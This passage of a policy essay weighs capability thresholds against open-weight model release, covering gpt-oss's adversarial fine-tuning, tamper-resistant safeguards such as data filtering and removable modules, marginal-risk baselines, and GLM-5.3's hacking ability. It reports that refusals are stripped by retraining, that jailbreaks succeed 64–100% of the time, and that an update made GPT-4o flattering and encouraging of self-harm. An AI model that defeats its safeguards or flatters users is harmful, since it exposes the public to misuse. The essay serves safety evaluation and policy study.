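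OpenAI changed its work in response to several of the urgent recommendations. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. It also added training exercises that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, described the assumed attacker, and showed how additional attempts affected the score on one test. Finally, it published results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed, which help readers see whether a low score came from a refusal or a lack of ability.

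METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. Its remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

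This is a serious gap because o3's classification could depend on ProtocolQA, the only one of the original four tests on which it had not beaten the experts. If a model has to beat the experts on all four to count as High, then o3 was below the threshold and the comparison with gpt-oss is informative. If three were enough, o3 would already have been High, and a model could be weaker than o3 and still be too dangerous. OpenAI's new TroubleshootingBench helps somewhat, since o3 fell short of the experts there too, but nobody outside the company could check which rule it had applied.

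Reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that the test measured something the others did not and that broader changes to its criteria were beyond the scope of this release. It also rejected two other urgent suggestions. One reviewer wanted it to use more elaborate tools throughout, but OpenAI had already tried some of these tools and expected little from running everything again. The other suggestion was to test how far an open model could fill in when closed models refuse. OpenAI saw little value in this because the closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions.

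OpenAI reports that it received 22 recommendations in total and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. According to the model card, OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's breakdown adds up to eight, perhaps because METR classed the request for clear criteria as only partly addressed.

METR's review supports only the conclusion that OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous was reasonably thorough after the changes, although by METR's count OpenAI implemented only two of METR's six suggestions for further tests. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI had not asked it to assess whether the thresholds were justified.

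### An internal standard and a moving baseline

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, say the approach seems sensible but object that it relied on an internal framework and a "moving target", without external oversight. They want shared standards for deciding when a model is safe enough to publish, with stricter conditions for more advanced models.

The part about oversight is slightly unfair, since three outside reviewers examined the method and OpenAI made changes in response. But OpenAI did judge its own model, in the sense that the reviewers could not stop the release. OpenAI also chose the questions they could address, decided which recommendations to accept, and applied thresholds it would not show them.

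OpenAI's tests illustrate the complaint about the baseline. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. It found that these models were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of biological ability available in open models. The same gpt-oss would have added more a few weeks earlier. SecureBio had finished its analysis before the two new models appeared, so OpenAI did the comparison with them itself.

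OpenAI may still have been right about the situation in August, since an attacker could download the newer models then too. But its reasoning would allow a series of releases to reach a dangerous level through small increases in capability. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say that developers should look at absolute risk as well as marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already available. OpenAI did both for gpt-oss, because it also compared the model with its High threshold.

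Özcan and colleagues also object that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's caution about its own releases could do little to limit what people were able to download from other developers.

The method may also be difficult for smaller developers to copy. OpenAI could imitate a sophisticated attacker because it has some of the best training systems. A developer with weaker systems might try in good faith to make its model dangerous, fail, and conclude that the model is safe, when a better-equipped attacker would have succeeded. Outside testers with strong training systems could help, but they would need access to the weights before release and enough time to do more than comment on a draft.

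### What gpt-oss leaves untested

The release shows that a capability threshold does not always rule out open weights. OpenAI tested gpt-oss as an open model, accounted for fine-tuning, found it below the High threshold and published it. OpenAI did not have to show that the model's refusals would survive fine-tuning, because a model below High can be released without the safeguards designed for that level.

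For the same reason, gpt-oss is poor evidence about models that reach the High threshold. Its built-in protections would probably not have been enough for a High model. Further training removed the refusals almost completely, and reducing the biology data had no obvious effect on the model's knowledge. If the fine-tuned version had reached High, OpenAI would have had to find another safeguard that worked on a downloaded copy or keep the weights private.

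The model was also weaker than OpenAI's best. It was competitive with the best open models of August 2025, but o3 was generally stronger, and ChatGPT agent had already reached the level OpenAI treated as High. The case shows that a company with thresholds can publish a good model somewhat behind its best, but not that it could publish its best one.

That gap soon mattered for cybersecurity too. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues placed all the models they had evaluated meaningfully below High in that category. By December, OpenAI expected its upcoming models would probably pose a high risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In September 2026 it placed Astra at Critical, the level above High. The old test results still apply to gpt-oss, at least as far as 2025 methods could improve it, but they are weak evidence of whether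 a newer open model would pass.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open-source models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, such as ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks. OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning to check whether gpt-oss was weak enough to publish without special protection. With a stronger model, the method would still be useful for testing whether the protection held when skilled people tried to remove it.

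### Later uses of the method

By April 2026, Meta's framework called for a similar test, with additional training in a dangerous subject, when Meta considers publishing a frontier model's weights. But neither the model card for Muse Glimmer nor the announcement of Muse Spark Open describes such a test. The omission matters more for Muse Spark Open, which even without additional training was probably above the kind of threshold that gpt-oss did not reach.

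DeepSeek took a partial step toward this kind of testing by running tests with its online service's protections switched off. Those tests show what someone could do with the downloaded model as it is, but not what they could do after training it further.

For a model like Muse Spark Open, a report that followed the gpt-oss paper would state how much computing power and expertise the testers used, how often the retrained model still refused, and how well it did on biology and hacking tests. It would also need to give the score at which the developer would have cancelled the release, which OpenAI did not disclose for gpt-oss.

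## Safeguards that remain once the weights are public

Premise 3 is that no sufficient safeguard survives publication of the weights. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that refusals offer little protection once someone retrains a model, so the premise depends on whether a developer can build a more lasting safeguard into the weights.

Account checks and monitoring only work when the developer hosts the model. A developer can release its filters along with the weights, but users can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusal training remains in the published weights but is easy to remove. Keeping a dangerous subject out of the model's training may protect for longer, because an attacker has to teach the model that subject before it can help.

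A durable safeguard is one built into the weights that keeps working after others modify the model. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can still undo any such safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing it too burdensome. Researchers usually measure that burden in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once, or in tokens, the words and word fragments the model reads during training.

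### Training weights to resist change

Early on, researchers tried to protect models that had already learned the dangerous material. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that this retraining achieves less.

Such defences did worse when other people tested them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite a review which found that defenders often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while independent testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred. They also ran their own tests on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using nine kinds of modification. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. They scored answers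 to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

TAR lowered the worst score for one Llama model by 0.12, but the protected model did much worse on a general knowledge test. Before any attack, it scored about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary version, partly because it no longer followed the answer format. Some other defences worked well against a deliberately weakened attack, and one cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but none withstood the attack at full strength. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify as those with 8 billion.

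### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute.

The researchers filtered the training text with a keyword search that flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. In the strict version, they dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training set. In the lighter version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

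The researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so they first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the answers side by side, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

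The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

Filtering failed mainly when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the missing information, which the filtered models used about as readily as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. They also tried teaching models false biology, which did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores.

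O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 steps is enough, because they say an attacker who can manage 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more for little extra money. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost under $200 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. They think good training data would be the greater obstacle, because the harmless dataset and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. That cost may deter an amateur, but the attacker in OpenAI's tests had a seven-figure budget for computing alone.

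OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data brought no such clear benefit, perhaps because it only reduced the amount of biology data, while *Deep Ignorance* removed every document its filter caught. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because developers publish little about their filters. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive".

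Removing individual tokens from training data can suppress a capability more effectively than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve the rest of biology. Filtering worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It needed about one-thirtieth to match a model filtered by document. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's ability in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

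The results for hostile retraining were more modest. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens it took for each model to match an unfiltered one on medical text. Filtering out individual tokens raised this number 13-fold compared with unlearning, in which the developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Filtering out whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, raised it only 1.5-fold. The two studies used different subjects and measures, but the comparison suggests that the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not hold for filtering in general. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to the computing power used to build them.

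### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering withholds knowledge of the subject from everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers and the developer's own paying customers. Training a second, unfiltered model would roughly double the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from a single training run. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited this work, by the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

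The method, called GRAM, has four steps:

1. The developer adds small modules to every layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject, and labels the training text by subject.
2. When the model reads general text, the main part learns as usual. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is switched on too, so that the main part learns to work with or without it.
3. When the model reads virology, for example, the virology module always learns from it. The main part learns from only some of this text (about half, in the principal experiment).
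4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module. Most of what the model learned about virology goes with it.

The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the model did nearly as well on general text as one trained normally on everything. GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the labels missing, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Text without a label still tended to update the matching module, so more of the knowledge ended up where the developer could delete it.

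The remaining sixty per cent is still a lot of ability, although in small models much of it probably reflects a general grasp of language. The test of hostile retraining was also very small, using about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover part of the removed ability. They trained models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that larger ones resisted retraining better. But they used the same number of tokens at every size, so the attack became smaller relative to the model's original training.

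Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls its results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks. They also do not know how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to modify existing models that use only some of their parts, called experts, at a time. The method moves dangerous knowledge into new experts, which the developer deletes before release. It then applies a light form of unlearning to whatever dangerous knowledge remains in the rest of the model. The protection therefore depends partly on unlearning, which retraining has often reversed.

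### Larger models, hacking and search tools

The largest model in the filtering and modular experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Muse Spark Open's 816 billion. The trends so far are mostly favourable, but Rathi and Radford warn that these trends could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. Casper and colleagues add that a model might infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text. Testing a small model could not rule out either possibility.

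Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model than biological knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmless and harmful technical work use the same vocabulary, so a model represents them similarly and separates them mainly in its later layers. A request to repair a vulnerability and a request to exploit it can differ little except in purpose, so erasing the harmful skill can easily damage the useful one.

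GRAM had a cybersecurity module trained on research papers, but the main part of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary code. The experiment shows that deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but it does not show that the model could no longer attack a computer. The gpt-oss tests suggested that hacking depends heavily on general skills, such as using tools well. A model that was more persistent and better at programming would therefore be better at hacking even if it had not been trained on any text about hacking, and no developer would want to remove those skills.

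Search tools weaken the case for filtering in biology too, because an agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) can look up much of what its weights lack. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model would add little. This is right about facts but less convincing about explanation, since a novice may be able to download a paper and still need help to understand it or to work out why an experiment failed. Filtering would offer more protection for practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, provided the model could not work it out from general science.

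Rathi and Radford see an advantage in forcing a model to look up information and reason about it, because this gives a monitoring system more evidence of what the user is doing. The advantage applies to a hosted service but not to a downloaded copy, which nobody is monitoring.

Premise 3 is therefore in doubt for biology, where filtering has worked on small models and a determined developer might make it work on large ones. The premise remains close to true for hacking. Filtering also does little about harmful tendencies that do not depend on specific knowledge, such as producing abusive text.

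### Staged release, vetted users and weaker models

A developer without a durable safeguard could still share more than a closed service. In a staged release, it gives people limited access before publishing the weights, watches for unexpected uses and changes its plans if necessary. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, it could restore the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads that OpenAI could not have withdrawn.

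A staged release keeps the model closed until the last stage, when anyone can download the weights. In the earlier stages, the developer can see how people use the unmodified model but learns little about what someone could do by retraining it, unless the developer tests that too.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes fields, developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. Researchers could then study and fine-tune the model on their own machines. But this is not an open release, since somebody has to decide who qualifies, and advocates of open weights object to that power. Also, if one recipient leaks the weights, the model becomes public without any of the safeguards the developer would have wanted for a public version.

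Publishing a weaker model, such as gpt-oss or Muse Glimmer, is open release, but it does not refute the claim that capability thresholds would rule out open-weight frontier models. Publishing a frontier model with one subject removed comes closer to refuting it. A hospital or a software company might hardly notice that advanced virology was missing, but removing hacking would make the model far less useful to the defenders who, according to Zuckerberg, need the same tools as attackers. With GRAM, a developer could publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for trusted customers, which might also benefit the developer commercially.

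Society can prepare for misuse however a model is released, including with fully open weights. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cybersecurity for power grids and nuclear facilities. These measures could reduce the residual risk under a framework like Meta's, which considers whether attackers can obtain materials. But they have to be working before the release, and they depend on laboratories, suppliers and governments that the developer doesn't control.

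### What a developer would have to show

A durable safeguard could in principle satisfy both OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks. To see what evidence that would take, suppose a developer uses a hypothetical score of 50 on a biology test as its threshold, trains a model with a removable biology module, and deletes the module before publishing the weights.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete model, for internal use | 70 |
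| Version for publication | 22 |
| After retraining on half a million tokens | 25 |
| After retraining on 300 million tokens | 41 |
| After the same retraining, with relevant papers supplied | 58 |

If the developer stopped testing at the fourth row, it could publish the model, but the fifth row shows that the safeguard is not sufficient. The tests must include combinations of methods because an attacker can combine them.

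A developer should test the model's safeguards against as much retraining as the attackers in its framework's threat scenarios could do. If those attackers include a group with a million dollars, a test that costs a few hundred dollars is no basis for release. The developer should also account for the data and expertise such a group could buy, and leave some margin for methods that appear after the release.

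The developer would have to run these tests on the model it intends to publish, after all other training is complete. Results from a model one-hundredth of the size can justify trying a method but not relying on it. People outside the company should repeat the attack with enough time and computing power, because independent testers have often broken defences that looked strong to their inventors. The developer should also decide in advance the score at which it would stop the release.

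For hacking, an evaluation of the safeguard would need to test whether the model can carry out complete attacks as an agent with ordinary tools, because a model can know little about security and still be a capable attacker. The evaluation should also report how much the safeguard reduces useful work such as finding and repairing vulnerabilities. A model that passes only because the safeguard made it a poor programmer would be safe to publish but would no longer be a frontier model.

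## Marginal risk and the rising capability of available models

A developer whose safeguards would not survive publication can still argue for releasing a model on the grounds that people can already download something about as dangerous. This argument concerns marginal risk, or how much a release adds to the existing danger. Under a framework that allows it, a company could publish a model that is over a threshold even though anyone can train away its refusals. Whether the argument works depends on how quickly open models improve, which also matters for the fourth premise, that every model near the frontier will soon be over a threshold.

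### Absolute and relative tests

Under an absolute threshold, a developer considers only what its model can do. A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen is over the threshold even if ten other models can do the same. Under a relative test, the developer considers what publishing the model would change, which would be very little in this case.

Frameworks mix absolute and relative thresholds. OpenAI's High level for biology is close to absolute because its baseline is fixed at 2021. DeepSeek's tiers and Meta's old "uniquely enable" test are relative.

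A relative test needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. A developer could compare its model with textbooks and search engines, with models anyone can download, or with all existing models, including closed ones. Including closed models is the most lenient choice and the hardest to defend. Attackers can misuse a monitored service only to the extent that they can get past its safeguards, so releasing the weights of an equally capable model may help them a great deal.

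Marginal risk became central to the debate about open models in 2024, when Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks.) The paper proposed that anyone assessing a threat first establish the risks and defences that exist without open models, then look for evidence of how much risk open models add. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, it found that existing research was not good enough to determine the added risk.

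Later that year, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar view. It found too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to conclude that restrictions would never be justified. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and keep the option of restricting future ones.

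Under NTIA's monitoring plan, the government would choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign and prepare possible responses. One warning sign would be the current capabilities of closed models, which suggest what open models will be able to do later. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during that period, because once a published model has a capability, it may be impossible to withdraw. The government would consider intervening only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and even then controls on physical materials might work better than controls on weights.

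The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since done some of this monitoring, testing several Chinese open-weight models in 2026 and publishing the results. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the administration's scheme for voluntary reviews of advanced models would leave out open ones. NTIA had wanted the government to define which models should be tested before their weights became widely available. Testing after publication can still warn defenders, but it is too late for the restrictions NTIA wanted to keep possible.

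Washington's other proposals mostly concern where a model comes from. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, the White House reaffirmed its "strong support" for open-weight models in November 2026, while two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese ones. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, also in The Straits Times, reports that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models but had not restricted the models themselves. None of these measures would depend on how dangerous a model is or remove any weights from the internet.

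### Closed models over the thresholds

The first half of the fourth premise, that the strongest models have reached the thresholds, is now in little doubt. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. But that July it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology, and on 1 September 2026 it placed Astra at Critical for hacking.

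Other developers had similar experiences. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a flaw in software to break into it) from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. In the same month Meta released Muse Spark, which had a probable high rating for chemical and biological risk.

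Some of these ratings mean only that a company could not rule out a dangerous ability. Such ratings are weaker evidence of danger, but that does little to help an open developer, because the duty to add safeguards follows from the rating. Crossing a threshold in just one area, as Muse Spark did, is enough to create that duty.

### How far open models trail

The gap between closed and open models has shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By mid-2026, the lag was about four months on Epoch's combined index.

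The lag in the abilities that thresholds cover could be longer or shorter than an average like this. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a direct measurement of the lag in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with the closed models that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

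One set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks. Someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security could do the easiest, while the hardest required more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI also found that the two models had similar hacking abilities.

AISI's second set of tests used simulated networks, in which a model had to plan and carry out a long attack. On one network, the attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

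The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so success there does not mean success against a well-protected company. But AISI did little to adapt its tools to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A full attempt at a simulated network also cost about $46 with the open GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could try more often with GLM-5.2. AISI warns against extending its result to other abilities, such as biology.

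AISI also said it could not predict from its tests whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April, though a partial answer came within weeks.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It delayed the release by two weeks for more safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

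Z.ai's own figures suggested that the model was better at finding flaws than at using them. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%. Nobody had independently checked these results at the time.

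Anthropic then tested the model itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in a form anyone can download. In its ExploitBench tests, which used flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes further tests in which researchers worked alongside the model. In one, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. The model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of the researcher's time.

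The safeguards did little to prevent such use. Anthropic's testers got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated cases, but the same techniques failed against Claude. Modifying the model to refuse less cut its refusal rate from over 90% to 2% or 3% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same. Other developers published altered versions within days of the launch.

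A model can trail the frontier and still carry a substantial marginal risk, depending on which models it is compared with. CAISI estimated on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier in hacking, so it added nothing new compared with all existing models. But as Kumari notes, some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 added a good deal compared with what an attacker could already download, and CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

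Critics quickly pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that the company was considering a stock market listing. It also notes that people often publish open models with their refusals removed, mainly to help defenders simulate attacks, and describes this part of the report as unsurprising. It adds that running the altered model well would take an enormous amount of computing power.

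Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but CAISI has no models to sell and its estimate broadly agrees with Anthropic's. The computing power people would need to run the full model themselves is a stronger objection, but it matters less for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai also published. Given public information about two known flaws, Flash combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 on Z.ai's own service. An attacker who wanted to avoid that service could run the published weights on rented computers, though probably at a different price.

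Tests by the security firm Irregular give a better reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 was nearly as capable as the newest closed models. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. AISI also found that open models trailed closed ones by more on long attacks than on short tasks. Still, three was the most Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

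For hacking, then, the fourth premise now looks close to true, although Z.ai has published no threshold that GLM-5.3 could cross. The evidence for biology is weaker. Kimi K3 scored about as well as Muse Spark 1.1 on Meta's biology questions, but knowledge tests alone do not show that Kimi K3 would help a novice as much as Muse Spark 1.1 would.

### What a developer could publish, and when

Suppose the best closed models gain one point a month on some scale of dangerous ability and reach a fixed threshold of 100 points in month 0. Open models trail them by four to seven months, the lag AISI found for hacking. A developer bound by its framework has models of different strengths, and none has a safeguard that would still work once the model's weights were published. The table shows the strongest model the developer could publish under each of three kinds of test.

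| | Month 3 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 103 | 109 |
| Best open model already available | 96 to 99 | 102 to 105 |
| Limit under the fixed threshold | Just under 100 | Just under 100 |
| Limit if it may not exceed the best open model | 96 to 99 | 102 to 105 |
| Limit if it may not exceed the best closed model | 103 | 109 |

In month 3 the fixed threshold is the more lenient of the first two tests. It allows the developer to publish a model that scores 99.9 points, which may be almost four points better than any model people can download. The developer could not publish that model if it were only allowed to match existing open models. Advocates who prefer relative tests because they expect them to be more lenient are therefore only sometimes right.

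By month 9 the order has reversed. Open models passed 100 points somewhere between month 4 and month 7, so a developer using the relative test can publish a model that scores over 100. The developer with the fixed threshold still has to stop just short of 100, and its best open model is now two to five points behind its competitors'. Holding back also protects people less than it did, since attackers can download the stronger models.

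Neither of these developers can publish a model equal to the best closed one in either month. Only the most lenient baseline allows that, because it treats a service with safeguards as equivalent to a model anyone can download. Publishing such a model in month 3 would give attackers one that is four to seven points better than any they could previously run without supervision.

The example also requires at least one developer that does not observe the threshold to publish a model above it first. If every open developer refused to exceed the best open model, open models would never become more capable, and they would fall further behind the frontier each month. Under a relative test, a cautious developer can therefore release a model only after a less cautious one has released a model at least as capable.

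The dates are not far from real ones. If month 0 was April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 arrived in month 4.

### Many small steps

A developer could avoid this standstill by allowing each release to add a little to what is already available. But the additions accumulate, and critics of relative tests compare this to a ratchet. Each public model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, and the baseline only rises because nobody can withdraw a model once it is public.

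In the earlier example, 5 of 100 science graduates succeed at a dangerous procedure without a model. Suppose every developer agrees not to publish a model that adds more than four successes to what the best open model allows. Five companies in turn release models that each add three, and the number of successes rises to 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20. Every company has kept to the rule, but together they have added 15 successes, which the rule would have stopped any one company from adding all at once. In general, if each release may add up to *d*, then *n* releases may add up to *n* × *d*, and the rule does not limit *n*.

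The baseline rose quickly in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking in June. CAISI found that Kimi K3, released the following month, was better, and GLM-5.3 overtook both in August. If a developer compared its model with the best open one at the start of a month of safety tests, a better open model could have been released before the tests ended, as happened to OpenAI with gpt-oss.

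One reply is that a developer should be responsible only for the risk its release adds. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, withholding a second one protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. This is a good argument for a single company that cannot influence the others, but every company can use it, and each would measure its added risk against the others' releases. The argument is also weaker when a developer cites a model it only expects a rival to publish, because the rival might be making the same calculation.

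A second reply is that the harm a given ability can do changes over time. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders using Mythos Preview had spent about four months looking for flaws, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 in critical software. An open model that arrives after those flaws have been patched is less dangerous than the same model would have been in April. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. The reply is weaker in biology and where people are slow to install patches, and a stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed.

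Developers could also limit the total increase in risk by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with current models. In the example, a limit of ten additional successes since the start would have allowed the first three releases and blocked the fourth. Developers who observe the limit could then no longer keep adding risk through a series of small increases. But this limit is again a fixed threshold, and it has the same problem that a developer who ignores it can keep releasing more capable models.

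For that reason the total is perhaps better suited to a government than to a company. NTIA's warning signs would have tracked the risk from all open models together, so a series of small releases could trigger a response even if no single one stood out. The government could also reduce the danger from models already in circulation by responding with measures other than restrictions on weights.

### Clauses about rivals

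Some frameworks include a version of the marginal-risk argument as a contingency. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

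Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision. If another company passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that this would add only slightly to the danger. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The worry is understandable, since the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for the rest. The clause's conditions offer some protection, particularly the promise to make any adjustment public. But OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased, and this relative test requires choosing a baseline, which is difficult. A series of adjustments, each too small to matter, could weaken the requirements, just as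 a series of releases raises the baseline.

Neither company appears to have announced that it has used its clause. OpenAI did not need its clause for gpt-oss because it judged the model to be below the High level. The release of GLM-5.3 looks much more like the situation the clause describes, since Anthropic found that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards. But less than three weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI said that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

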